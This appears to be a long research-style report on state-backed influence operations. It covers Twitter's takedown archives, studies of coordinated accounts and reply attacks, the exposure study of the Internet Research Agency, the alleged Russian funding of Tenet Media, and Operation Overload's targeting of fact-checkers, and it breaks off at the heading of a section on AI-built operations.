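The seeds in the field trials had agreed to help, but hostile operators can rarely count on such help. The fullest public record of how they work without it comes from accounts that Twitter removed. In October 2018 the company began publishing the posts of accounts it linked to governments. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (2023) lists 23 operations, 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets in this archive.

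### The archive and its control users

Twitter released each removed account's whole timeline, including anything it had posted before an operation took it over. According to *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021), Twitter disguised the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers in the public version, but researchers could apply for the original names.

The archive shows what removed accounts did, but not whether it was unusual. Someone who retweets politicians all day could be an operator or just an enthusiast. In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) therefore added control users for 26 campaigns that Twitter had attributed to 16 state actors. If a removed account used #election on 10 September 2019, they looked for other accounts that used it that day and collected up to 100 of each one's posts. This produced more than 13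 million posts by 303,000 control users.

The 2023 study also reported that thirteen states were working together strategically on Twitter. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, checked that claim against the control users in 197 tests and found no evidence for it. Accounts from an Egyptian and Emirati operation seemed to have an unusual amount of contact with accounts from a Qatari one, but control users who discussed the same topics showed similar patterns.

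The dataset includes full timelines for removed accounts, which can cover many years, but only fragments of control users' timelines. For the Ecuadorian campaign, it has about 890 posts per removed account and 36 per control user. A network built from these posts will therefore show much more of what the operation's accounts did than of what other users did.

### Coordinated accounts in the 2019 British election

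Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, measured how well placed coordinated accounts were to spread messages. Their first dataset had 49,331 retweet cascades from the 2019 British general election. They scored the 4,116 that had at least 15 users, at least one coordinated account and no connected part too large to process.

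Twitter had not removed these coordinated accounts. An algorithm had flagged them because they behaved very much alike, so some may have belonged to keen party supporters. Di Marco and colleagues also had to guess who had retweeted from whom, and assumed that people retweeted from the most recent retweeter they followed.

For each cascade, they counted the other users who had retweeted directly from a coordinated account. They compared this with the highest count that the same number of coordinated accounts could have achieved in that cascade:

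**ρ = users directly influenced by the coordinated accounts ÷ users they could have influenced from the best positions**

Suppose a post has one retweeter, who passes it to three more people. One of those three passes it to another three, and a second passes it to another two, so the cascade has ten users, including the author. Three coordinated accounts would have the most direct influence, reaching six other users, if they were the first retweeter and the two people who then passed the post on. If they were instead the person who passed it to another three and two of those three, they would directly influence only one other user of a possible six, so ρ would be one sixth.

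Trying every arrangement is impossible in a large cascade, because there are more than 10²³ ways to place ten accounts among 1,000 users. Di Marco and colleagues found a much faster method that starts at the ends of the cascade and works back towards the original post. For each user, it stores the best score available further down the cascade for every possible number of coordinated accounts, both if that user is coordinated and if not. Combining these scores gives the exact best placement for the whole cascade.

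The coordinated accounts often scored well in small cascades. In larger cascades with more coordinated accounts, ρ fell to about 10 per cent, which Di Marco and colleagues interpret as limited influence.

That figure may overstate how badly the accounts were placed, because it compares them with the best possible placement, which nobody could have known in advance. In a large cascade, the best position is often the original poster's. If 999 people retweeted directly from one person, ten coordinated accounts that included the original poster could influence the 990 others. Ten accounts in random positions would influence about ten people on average, for a ρ of 1 per cent, so a score of 10 per cent would be ten times better than chance. Di Marco and colleagues compared the British accounts only with the best placement, so their result doesn't show whether the accounts were better or worse placed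 than ordinary users.

### Removed accounts in retweet networks

The second part of the study examined accounts that Twitter had removed, and it did include a random comparison. For each campaign in Seckin's dataset, Di Marco and colleagues built a network with links from each user to the people who retweeted them. They kept only unusually strong links and the largest connected group of users. Nineteen networks had at least 100 users and one removed account, and the main results cover the 16 with at least 500 users.

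They then simulated cascades with the independent cascade model, using all the removed accounts in a network as seeds and giving the message a 30 per cent chance of passing along each link. They repeated the simulation with the same number of seeds, first chosen at random and then taken from the network's core. To find the core, they removed users with only one link until none were left, then users with two links, and so on. The users who lasted longest formed the core.

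The table shows how the removed accounts compared with the core seeds in the campaigns that the researchers single out.

| Operations | Networks | Removed accounts per network | Share of the network's users | Reach compared with core seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 5 | 34 to 269 | 1 to 17 per cent | Higher in most networks |
| Ecuador | 1 | 304 | 5 per cent | Higher |
| Cuba | 1 | 422 | 4 per cent | Tended to be higher |
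| Russia | 4 | 7 to 1,354 | Under 1 to 24 per cent | Generally weaker than in the campaigns above |
| China | 1 | 150 | 1 per cent | Generally weaker |
| Thailand | 1 | 84 | 15 per cent | Generally weaker |

Random seeds usually, but not always, reached the fewest people. Where the removed accounts reached fewer people than the core seeds, the difference tended to be small. The number of removed accounts in a network did not explain which campaigns did well.

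Di Marco and colleagues wanted to know why these accounts looked so much more influential than the British ones. They took one branching tree from each network, starting from the user who could reach the most others, and scored it the same way as the British cascades. Most trees scored high, so the scoring method did not cause the difference. But each tree combines retweets of many different posts, and any distortion in the network also affects the tree.

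### How much the network results can support

Twitter removed about 13,900 accounts across the 16 campaigns, but only about 5,300 were still in the networks after Di Marco and colleagues dropped weak links and small groups. In one Iranian campaign, 269 of 2,519 remained. The simulations therefore show how well placed an operation's better-connected accounts were, and leave out the rest, which an operator would also have spent effort on.

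The uneven timelines probably also affected which links remained in the network. Two users are more likely to have a strong link if the dataset covers years of their activity rather than a day. Retweets between two removed accounts are especially well documented, because the dataset includes both complete timelines.

In data from the 2017 French presidential election, *Socio-Linguistic Characteristics of Coordinated Inauthentic Accounts* (2023) found that coordinated accounts received about 10,700 retweets from one another and 22,000 from users who were probably not coordinated. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) identified 11 coordinated groups with 541 accounts in the first months of the war. Each group promoted a small set of accounts, but these generally got little engagement from anyone outside the groups.

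When every removed account is a seed, retweets between them add nothing to the simulated cascade because all of them are active from the start. But they can distort the comparison with core seeds. A group of accounts that constantly retweet one another will look like part of the core, so some of the "core seeds" may be the operation's own accounts. That overlap would help explain why the two sets of seeds reach similar numbers of people.

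The core is also a fairly low standard. Core users tend to reach the same people as one another, like the best-connected physicists in the influence maximization study, so an operation could beat the core seeds just by having its accounts more spread out across the network. Di Marco and colleagues acknowledge that neither comparison shows how close an operation came to the best possible result.

Large operations pose another difficulty, because the seeds themselves count towards the total reached. In the main Emirati network, 37 per cent of users were removed accounts, so every simulation began with 37 per cent of the network already active. If the removed accounts then reached another 10 per cent of users and the core seeds another 20 per cent, the totals would be 47 and 57 per cent. These look fairly similar, even though the core seeds reached twice as many new people. Spain's removed accounts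 made up 51 per cent of their network, but that network was too small for the main results.

The simulations gave every connection the same chance of passing on a message. At 30 per cent, the average user in these networks would directly activate between 0.4 and 1 other people, whereas the average web link in Bakshy's Twitter data got 0.14 reposts in total. Di Marco and colleagues repeated the simulations with chances from 10 to 90 per cent, and the ranking of the three kinds of seed barely changed. They assumed throughout, as the Indiana model does, that everyone is equally persuasive.

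Di Marco and colleagues describe their results as estimates of potential and do not claim to have reconstructed how messages actually spread. The results suggest that several operations got some of their own accounts into good positions in the network. This differs from hub targeting, in which an operator tries to use the position of somebody outside the operation.

### Replies to prominent people

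The archive has better evidence on operations that target hubs by replying to their posts. In *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025) examined 43 datasets on removed accounts, which Twitter released between 2018 and 2021. These accounts sent 17.9 million replies to about 1.8 million people and organisations outside the operations.

Most of the replies were scattered across many tweets. Pote and colleagues counted a tweet as the target of a coordinated attack if it received at least five replies from removed accounts. Only 96,041 of the more than 15 million tweets that these accounts replied to met that standard. The attacked tweets came from 15,016 accounts, under 1 per cent of all the accounts that received replies from the operations.

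The targets tended to be prominent. Among those still on Twitter when Pote and colleagues collected their data, the median target had 22,540 followers, compared with 114 for the median ordinary user who replied to the attacked tweets. The median target had one tweet attacked, and the median attacked tweet received eight replies from the operation, typically within a few hours. But 54 tweets received more than 1,000 each.

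Pote and colleagues manually looked up the professions of the targets of two campaigns. The Serbian campaign promoted President Aleksandar Vučić and his party, and tried to make the opposition look unpopular by filling its posts with negative comments. It had 1,175 targets, including 102 journalists, 99 state officials, 76 news organisations and 43 politicians. More than half of the targets were in Serbia. The Egyptian campaign had 372 targets across the Middle East and North Africa, including 67 news organisations, 52 journalists and 29 officials. Saudi Arabia had the most targets, with 74.

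These targets include both hubs and likely opinion leaders, but their prominence doesn't prove that the operators preferred hubs, because ordinary people also reply to famous accounts more than to obscure ones. *Engaging with others* (Linvill and Warren, 2020) compared replies by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that posed as American users around the 2016 presidential election, with replies by other politically active users. The people the agency's accounts replied to had fewer followers.

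Linvill and Warren also found that the agency's tactics changed over time. New accounts first replied to prominent people in the communities they wanted to join. Replies to outsiders made up about 15 per cent of a typical political account's early output, then fell below 5 per cent within its first 1,000 tweets. After that, the accounts posted a mix of their own material and retweets while their followings grew. From autumn 2016, more than 90 per cent of their output was retweets of real users.

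Over the following months they retweeted more than 100,000 real accounts, most of them fairly small and already in agreement with the persona that retweeted them. Linvill and Warren suggest the aim was to make these people more prominent. The agency seems to have used hubs to get noticed, then put most of its effort into ordinary people. It may have been mistaken about what worked, and another operator might choose differently. The follower counts also date from January 2019, so they leave out real users who had closed or lost their accounts by then.

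It is unclear whether reply attacks change anyone's mind. Pote and colleagues compared the attacked tweets with later tweets by the same people. The attacked tweets had a median of 31 replies, against 22 for the others, but fewer likes and retweets. That could mean that hostile replies discouraged readers from endorsing a tweet, or that operations chose more controversial tweets. Replies from removed accounts got slightly more likes on average than other replies, but those likes may have come from the same operation.

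### How the researchers detected reply attacks

Pote and colleagues trained one model to recognise attacked tweets and another to recognise the accounts that took part in the attacks. They trained the first on 3,866 attacked tweets and the same number of later tweets by the same people. This model uses features such as how quickly replies arrive, how similar they are and how much engagement they get. Given one attacked tweet and one other tweet, it ranks the attacked one higher 88 per cent of the time.

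The model for accounts does the equivalent 97 per cent of the time. Its most useful measure is how closely an account's replies resemble other people's replies to the same tweet. The median age of accounts in an attack was about four months, compared with two years for other repliers.

These scores come from tests with equal numbers of operation accounts and ordinary users, but fewer than 1 per cent of the accounts that replied to attacked tweets belonged to an operation. When Pote and colleagues kept the real proportions in their test data, 30 per cent of the accounts that the model flagged were ordinary users, and it missed 28 per cent of the operation's accounts. A platform that suspended everyone the model flagged would silence many ordinary users, so the model is better suited to choosing accounts for a person to review.

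The models also worked less well on campaigns they had not been trained on, and those trained on the Serbian data did particularly poorly on campaigns from other countries. All the replies came from operations that Twitter had disclosed by the end of 2021, before language models were in wide use, so the models still need to be tested on machine-written replies. Even so, Pote and colleagues suggest that platforms could watch the replies to journalists and politicians for early signs of a campaign, because operations gather around prominent people.

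### Who saw the Internet Research Agency's tweets

Unlike these studies, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) measured what readers thought. It covered 1,496 American Twitter users whom the polling company YouGov had surveyed several times during the 2016 campaign. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion tweets from the accounts these people followed and used Twitter's archive to identify those that came from foreign operations.

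From their sample, Eady and colleagues estimate that at least one Russian tweet appeared in the feeds of about 32 million Americans. But most of those people had very few of these tweets in their feeds. One per cent of the survey's respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. Exposure to politicians and the national news media was much less concentrated.

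The agency's output was just as uneven, with one per cent of its accounts producing 89 per cent of the Russian material in people's feeds. The agency had thousands of accounts, so that one per cent was only a few dozen. This is a reason to doubt that an operator who can create accounts automatically would reach ten times as many readers with ten times as many accounts.

Few people followed the agency's accounts directly. Most of the exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts, whose share was 75 to 80 per cent by election day. The agency therefore depended on other people to pass its messages on, which is broadly consistent with the two-step flow. Eady and colleagues do not divide these retweeters by number of followers, so it is unclear how much of the audience came through hubs.

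The survey covered eight policy issues, political ideology, how far apart people thought the two candidates were, and voting. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the number of Russian tweets in people's feeds and how much their answers changed over the campaign. When they compared actual exposure with none, the estimated change in the vote for Donald Trump was a fall of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78.

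The campaign probably had little effect, partly because the people most exposed to it were strong Republicans, who already tended to support Trump. They had about nine times as many Russian tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Other posts also far outnumbered the Russian tweets. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed had about four Russian tweets a day, along with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians.

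The study is good evidence against a large effect on the people it surveyed, but a small one remains possible. For nearly all the issue and polarisation measures, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship stronger than 0.2 standard deviations. Months of following progressive creators moved policy views by about 0.1 standard deviations, so the study could have missed an effect of that size. It also did not assign tweets at random, and people may not have read every tweet in their feeds. Because so few people received most of the exposure, the results are weak evidence about what would happen if an operation reached undecided voters.

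Eady and colleagues could trace only tweets and retweets from accounts on Twitter's list. If a columnist saw a Russian claim and repeated it in an article, they would have counted the article as ordinary news. They also point out that the campaign may have had its greatest effect indirectly, by persuading Americans that it had worked and so weakening trust in elections.

### Why successful hub targeting is hard to find in takedown data

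The columnist's article is an example of a wider problem. A platform that removes fake accounts has no reason to remove a real commentator who sincerely repeats what one of them said, so the commentator's posts never enter the archive. If the commentator retweeted the fake account, a researcher might still find the connection by collecting other people's posts, as Eady and colleagues did, but a claim put into the commentator's own words may leave nothing to find. An archive will therefore contain the failed approaches to hubs but miss much of what happened when an approach succeeded.

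The archives also include only operations that a platform caught. If a platform caught 18 of 30 operations that relied on crowds of fake accounts, but only one of ten that relied on persuading hubs, hub targeting would account for about 5 per cent of the operations in its archive but 25 per cent of all 40.

Twitter's archive may leave out much of an operation, even a well-documented one. In June 2020 Twitter added to the archive 7,340 accounts that it attributed to Turkey's governing party. *Information Operations in Turkey* describes another 7,973 suspected accounts that the researchers found still active on the platform. The researchers could not be as certain about these accounts as Twitter was about the ones it removed, but there were more of them.

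This bias can make operations look either weaker or stronger than they are. Journalists and investigators are drawn to campaigns that get attention, so platforms may catch some successful operations sooner than ones nobody notices. Twitter never explained in detail how it identified the accounts, and outside researchers can't work out which effect is larger.

Many of the operations that platforms caught had almost no audience. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 American midterm elections. They posted 705,864 tweets, 84 per cent of which got no likes. This is strong evidence that posting in bulk often fails, but much weaker evidence about hub targeting, because an operator who won over one popular commentator could reach a large audience even if its own accounts got hardly any likes.

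Takedown data capture some routes to a hub's audience better than others. Reply attacks leave many posts by fake accounts, so the data record them fairly well. Persuading or paying a hub may leave no such posts, so researchers who study those routes need court records, leaked documents or the hub's own description of what happened.

### What researchers can obtain in 2026

X, formerly Twitter, no longer offers the archive to the public, though Pote and colleagues report that it was online until summer 2024. The company has also closed the interface that researchers used to download posts, and Seckin and colleagues describe the cost of collecting new data as prohibitive. Nobody could now build their control groups the same way at a reasonable price.

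Seckin's dataset, which covers 26 campaigns and their control users, is still available to download. It includes follower counts, retweets and replies, so researchers can use it to study whom the operations engaged with. But every account name is disguised, which protects privacy but prevents researchers from looking up whether a target was a journalist or a footballer. The replication files for the reply-attack study are also public, released as *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Campaigns* (2024). All these data come from operations that predate current language models. AI companies' reports cover newer operations, but mostly from the operator's side.

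In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, reports that 200 of them posted about American AI and energy policy. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, these accounts targeted and amplified content from real Americans, which resembles the Internet Research Agency's later tactics. The number of accounts does not show how many people read their posts or whether any hub shared them.

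DiResta calls this X's first public takedown in years. Platforms used to give outside researchers the posts involved in such takedowns, so the researchers could check who was behind an operation, follow it onto other platforms and see whether anyone had paid attention. Between 2019 and 2024, DiResta's former team at the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations.

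For Facebook and Instagram, the main public source is the threat reports published by their owner, Meta. Seckin and colleagues found such reports useful for describing operations but inadequate for telling coordinated accounts from ordinary ones, which requires posts from both. The large study of how posts spread on Facebook during the 2020 election had better data, but only because Meta took part.

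## Tenet Media and Operation Overload: paying commentators and pressing fact-checkers

Court records can contain information that takedown data lack, such as who paid a hub and what the payer wanted in return. In one case, American prosecutors allege that Russia secretly funded Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that published videos by well-known right-wing commentators. Another pro-Russian operation, Operation Overload or Matryoshka, approached journalists and fact-checkers without offering them money. Both operations approached opinion leaders but did not need to change their minds.

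### The money behind Tenet Media

In September 2024 a federal grand jury in New York indicted two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024) charges them with conspiring to launder money and to violate the law that requires agents of foreign governments to register. The indictment refers to Tenet, its founders and its commentators only by codes, but reporters have identified the founders as a Canadian couple, Lauren Chen and Liam Donovan.

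Both of Tenet Media's founders had worked for RT. One of their producers at the time found that many people agreed to be interviewed, then declined when they heard RT's name. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union, Britain and Canada banned RT's broadcasts and American distributors dropped it, which gave it even more reason to work through others.

Prosecutors allege that Tenet received about 30 transfers from abroad between October 2023 and August 2024, totalling $9.7 million, or nearly 90 per cent of all the money paid into its account. The transfers came from seven shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. The note on one transfer, for $318,800, described it as a purchase of iPhones. Tenet passed about $8.7 million of the money on to the production companies of three commentators.

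One commentator, with 2.4 million YouTube subscribers, agreed to host four videos a week for $400,000 a month, plus a $100,000 signing bonus. Another, with 1.3 million subscribers, got $100,000 for each weekly video. One of the founders had warned the backers that advertising and sponsors were very unlikely to cover such fees. The backers wanted to go ahead anyway, although an ordinary investor would probably have declined.

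### What the commentators were told

According to the indictment, the founders told these two commentators that the money came from Eduard Grigoriann, a private investor in western Europe who did not in fact exist. When one commentator asked about him, the founders passed on a one-page profile describing an invented career at a multinational bank. The commentator objected that the profile's mention of "social justice" sounded too left-wing, but signed after further negotiations.

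The deception was often careless. One of the supposed assistants to the investor repeatedly misspelled the investor's surname. "Grigoriann", who was supposedly in Paris, joined a video meeting an hour early, when it was almost the agreed time in Moscow, and then searched online for the time in Paris.

St. Denis (2026) reports in *The Canadians Tied to a Russian Influence Scandal Are Back* that all six of Tenet's commentators have said they did not know about the Russian money. Prosecutors describe the two with the largest contracts as victims of the deception. Prosecutors did not charge the founders, although they quote private messages in which the couple called their backers "the Russians". Chen denies the allegations and says the videos expressed the creators' sincere beliefs.

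No court has tested these allegations at trial. The two defendants probably remain in Russia, and by May 2026 the Justice Department had released no updates on the prosecution. *The Battle for the American Mind*, an article in the journalism magazine CJR (2026), describes the case as open but stalled.

### What the payments bought

Tenet published nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. That is about 8,000 views per video, and the $9.7 million works out to about 60 cents per view. The true cost per view was lower, because Tenet also posted on TikTok, Instagram, X and other platforms. Many of the videos were probably short clips, since the company's channel on Rumble, a video site popular with the American right, held only 560. Those 560 videos totaled more than 302 hours, according to *Outsourcing an Information Operation* (2025).

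The payments seem to have done little to change the opinions the commentators expressed. Media Bias Detector's *Worried about the Russians dividing America* used a language model to analyse 813 Tenet videos and found that pro-Russian talking points did not feature heavily. Tenet covered Russia less, and less favourably, than the commentator Tucker Carlson did. Its videos mostly covered American disputes over subjects such as immigration, race and gender. Prosecutors argue that this suited Russia too, because widening divisions in the United States could weaken opposition to the war in Ukraine.

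Aengus Bridgman and Jean-Romain Roy found that the commentators had also been among the most frequent sharers of pro-Russian narratives over the previous four years (The Tyee, 2024). They examined more than 4,000 episodes from Tenet and from three of its commentators' own channels, some of them older than the company. In *Russian Funding of US and Canadian Political Influencers*, Bridgman, Abrahams and colleagues (2024) concluded that Russia had chosen voices that were already pro-Russian or divisive and given them more money.

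There were exceptions. After gunmen killed about 145 people at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, ISIS claimed responsibility. Prosecutors allege that Afanasyeva, one of the two RT employees, then asked for a video that focused on Ukraine and the United States instead. One of the founders passed the request to a commentator and reported that he was "happy to cover it". Another time, a producer complained that a video of an American commentator admiring a Russian supermarket felt like "overt shilling", but one of the founders wanted it published anyway.

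These requests show that RT could sometimes place a particular claim, but they don't show how much the commentators' output changed overall, which depends on what they would have made without the money. At $400,000 a month, ten months of the larger contract would cost $4 million. That commentator produced about 130 videos for Tenet, so each would have cost roughly $31,000. If he would have made 100 similar videos anyway, RT would have paid $4 million for only 30 additional ones, or about $133,000 each.

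RT also got less access to the commentators' audiences than the fees might suggest. The fees paid for the commentators' work for Tenet, but their contracts did not oblige them to share its posts from their own accounts. In February 2024, Afanasyeva complained that three of them had shared none of the company's raw videos on X and that another had shared only one that week. She then repeated the request through a second fake identity.

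RT had much more control over Tenet's own accounts. In the first half of 2024, Afanasyeva supplied about 841 clips, which Tenet's staff routinely posted. From June, the founders let the two RT employees post directly. But these clips appeared under the company's name. In the Indonesian vaccination campaign, audiences responded less to messages that a celebrity had only passed on. If American audiences are similar, Tenet's clips benefited only partly from the trust its commentators had earned.

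People who study such operations disagree about whether RT got its money's worth. Ben Scott, head of Reset Tech, a nonprofit that tracks disinformation, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Tenet had given its backers "extraordinary value". The Logic also reported Scott's view that Elon Musk, the owner of X, had "dramatically" increased Tenet's audience. Bridgman and colleagues classed the case as moderate, one level below a major incident. They found many Canadian influencers repackaging Tenet's content, but no evidence that the company or its commentators had influenced Canadian politicians. About a quarter of Canadians could recognise at least one of the commentators from a photograph, but the commentators had built most of that fame before RT paid them. Nobody surveyed viewers before and after to see whether Tenet had changed their opinions.

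### Paid influencers in Romania

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23 per cent of the vote. Romania's domestic intelligence service reported that one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 over the previous month to accounts that promoted Georgescu. That is less than the monthly fee in Tenet's larger contract. The president declassified the service's documents in December, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing manipulation of voters and undeclared campaign funding.

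Those official findings left open who was behind the wider campaign. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the money for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. In that campaign, influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and comments under their videos then promoted Georgescu. The party denied meaning to help him. How far Russia directed events is also disputed, as is how many votes the paid posts changed. The surprising result doesn't show the posts' effect, because Georgescu also drew on widespread anger at the established parties.

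### How Operation Overload approached fact-checkers

Operation Overload targets journalists, researchers and fact-checkers, whose job is to tell others what is true. Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) traced the campaign back to at least August 2023 in *Operation Overload*. The operators posted a fake video or image first on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on Kremlin-aligned websites. Next, accounts on X pointed news organisations to it and asked them to check whether it was true. Finally, people posing as concerned citizens emailed links to the earlier posts.

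Because the fake appeared in several places and formats, it seemed to be spreading by itself already. Many videos carried the logo of a real broadcaster. One, made to look like an Al Jazeera report, claimed that a Ukrainian refugee had burned down a DNA laboratory after learning that he was only 8 per cent Ukrainian. Another accused a French fact-checker of paying for anti-Ukrainian graffiti so that her own programme could blame Russia for it.

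According to Atanasova and colleagues, the operators wanted to use up fact-checkers' time and get them to publicise the claims, even by refuting them. When a journalist at the German newsroom CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails, the sender thanked the newsroom for its assessment and asked whether as many people as possible could see its work. The emails arrived from Monday to Friday and paused for some Western public holidays, which suggests that the senders were doing this as a job.

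More than 800 organisations received requests through X. The number of emails is less certain. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, Gilbert's WIRED article on a later investigation of the operation, reports up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients since September 2024. The investigators themselves had recorded just over 700, according to *Operation Overload*, a summary by CheckFirst, the Finnish company that worked on both investigations. Multiplying 700 by 240 gives almost 170,000, so the higher figure seems to be based on every recipient getting every email. In *AI-powered propaganda*, Debunk.org, one of the targets, analysed 339 emails it had received. If that number was typical, the total was closer to 80,000.

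### More content from free AI tools

The later investigation found 587 different fakes from September 2024 to May 2025, compared with 230 in the year to June 2024. The number of videos rose from 150 to 367. Most of the newer material involved AI, and the investigators attributed the increase to free consumer tools. They were almost certain that some pictures of Muslim migrants rioting in European cities came from the image generator Flux AI. In a video posted before Germany's 2025 election, a cloned voice made a French academic seem to urge Germans to riot and vote for a far-right party. The original footage showed her discussing a social science prize.

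The operation used AI to make the fakes, but not to write the emails or persuade the people it contacted. It was still using synthetic media in 2026. HSToday's *Report Highlights AI-Driven Russian Bot Network Using Scandals for Influence Operations* describes a campaign that February in which the network used the crimes of the American sex offender Jeffrey Epstein to discredit Western politicians.

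Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which compares Overload with several other operations, concludes that AI has made them faster and larger but that their content remains unsophisticated. The lack of sophistication may matter less for Overload than for most operations, because a fact-checker might spend an hour on a clumsy fake that few viewers would have believed.

### Whether coverage spread the claims

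Atanasova and colleagues looked for coverage of about 50 of the fake videos and graffiti pictures and found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news organisations. That is an average of five per fake, although some drew dozens and others presumably drew few or none. If the operators sent each fake to all 800 organisations, about 0.6 per cent of those attempts would have led to an article. The real rate could be higher, because each fake probably went to fewer organisations, or lower, because some articles only reported what another fact-checker had published.

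The articles show that the operation took up newsrooms' time and gained some publicity, but not how many people read them or what those readers came to believe. An article headed "fake" may leave most readers less likely to believe the story. The operator's gain per attempt, measured as the average change in opinion, could then be negative however many people the article reached.

Most of the posts did badly without help from news organisations. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) covers about 300 accounts between April and June 2025. X had removed 73 per cent of the posts in the sample, up from 20 per cent in the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky had each removed more than 90 per cent. The analysts found no notable engagement from real users with the posts that remained. Posts on Bluesky averaged less than one like.

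In May 2025, videos from 13 TikTok accounts had 3 million views before the platform acted. It is unclear how many of those views came from people, because ISD's analysts found TikTok accounts with more likes than views, which usually indicates artificial engagement.

The operation's best-known success came through Elon Musk, a different kind of hub from the fact-checkers. The Washington Post's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025) covers the operation's attack on USAID, the American foreign aid agency. A fake E! News video claimed that the agency had paid film stars to visit Ukraine. Musk, who was already leading a campaign against the agency, was among the people who reposted it. His repost probably exposed more people to the claim than fact-checkers' articles did for most of the other fakes.

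### Does debunking help the operation?

Some argue for publishing less because a debunk can introduce a false claim to people who would otherwise never have seen it. Atanasova and colleagues point to the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable after hearing it several times. They also found fact-checkers duplicating one another's work, which takes time they could spend on more harmful claims. ISD adds that regular reports on operations with little impact can make those operations look powerful and reduce public trust. It recommends covering Overload only if its posts gain notable engagement from real users, its tactics change, or large datasets reveal patterns that would help platforms and users detect its content.

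The argument for publishing is that people who have already seen a false claim would otherwise get no correction. Some of Overload's fakes circulated widely in Russian before they reached western Europe, and Ukrainian and other eastern European fact-checkers were among the most active in debunking them. Publicity can also make the operation less effective. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that the operation's impact on fact-checkers in south-eastern Europe has fallen sharply because of greater awareness and better digital security. ISD's analysts think growing awareness among platforms may also explain why the platforms removed more posts.

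The disagreement depends mainly on how many people have already seen the claim. Suppose 2,000 people have watched a fake video and 200 of them believe it. A debunk then reaches 50,000 readers, of whom 500 had watched the video and 50 believed it. If the debunk changes the minds of half of those believers, it corrects 25 people. But if one in a thousand of the other 49,500 remembers the claim and forgets that it was false, the debunk creates about 50 new believers.

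Now suppose 2 million people have seen the video, 200,000 believe it, and 5,000 of the debunk's 50,000 readers had watched it. At the same rates, the debunk corrects 250 people and misleads 45. These numbers are invented, and debunking is worthwhile in both cases if no reader forgets the correction. But the example shows why a fact-checker might reasonably ignore a fake with a tiny audience and respond quickly once somebody like Musk has shared it.

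CheckFirst recommends that journalists avoid reporting on isolated fakes and, when they do mention one, explain that it belongs to a larger campaign. Readers then learn how to recognise the next fake as well as that this one is false. This approach also takes fact-checkers less time, since one article can cover twenty fakes.

### Cost, exposure and the hub's own motives

| | Tenet Media | Operation Overload |
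|---|---|---|
| Known cost | About $9.7 million in foreign transfers | Unknown; free AI tools and email accounts, plus hired accounts on X |
| Hubs approached | Six commentators joined | More than 800 organisations |
| Use of AI | None alleged | Most new fakes from September 2024 to May 2025 |
| What the hub was told | A private investor was paying | A concerned citizen wanted something checked |
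| After exposure | Closed within the month | Still active more than two years later |

Exposure was much more dangerous for Tenet than for Overload because Tenet's payments left a trail of contracts, bank transfers and private messages. FBI agents searched the founders' home, and YouTube removed the company's channel and four others linked to Chen. Overload relied on anonymous accounts, which its operators could replace. Activists and the news agency AFP described part of the operation in January 2024, which may have suited operators who wanted press attention.

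The commentators lost little. St. Denis found that they had become more prominent since the indictment, and by 2026 one of them had 6 million YouTube subscribers. Their example may make others more willing to accept money from an unfamiliar investor. The chance of being caught in the United States may also have fallen, because CJR reports that the Trump administration closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence in early 2025.

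In both operations, the hubs' own motives limited what the operators could achieve. The commentators wanted the fees but also needed to keep their viewers, few of whom had come for news about Ukraine. They mostly continued to talk about American politics and often ignored requests to share Tenet's posts. The fact-checkers wanted to protect the public from falsehoods, so they were unusually likely to examine a stranger's claim, but almost certain to label it false if they published anything. Musk had a political reason to share the film-star story and no professional duty to check it first, so he presented it to his followers as true.

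Neither operation depended on persuasive writing. Tenet's backers got their contracts with a flimsy profile and a lot of money. Overload's emails only had to get a fact-checker to open a link. A more persuasive language model might have helped either operation, but they provide little evidence about how well such a model could win over a sceptical commentator who is not being paid.

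## Influence operations built with Claude, ChatGPT and open models, 2025–2026

Tenet Media's backers relied on money, and Operation Overload used AI mainly to make fake videos and pictures. In both cases, people still planned the operation and contacted the targets. Some researchers expect AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to take over that work. Operations that AI companies and journalists disclosed in 2025 and 2026 show how much of it agents have taken over, and how often the operators tried to use hubs.

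### The swarm prediction

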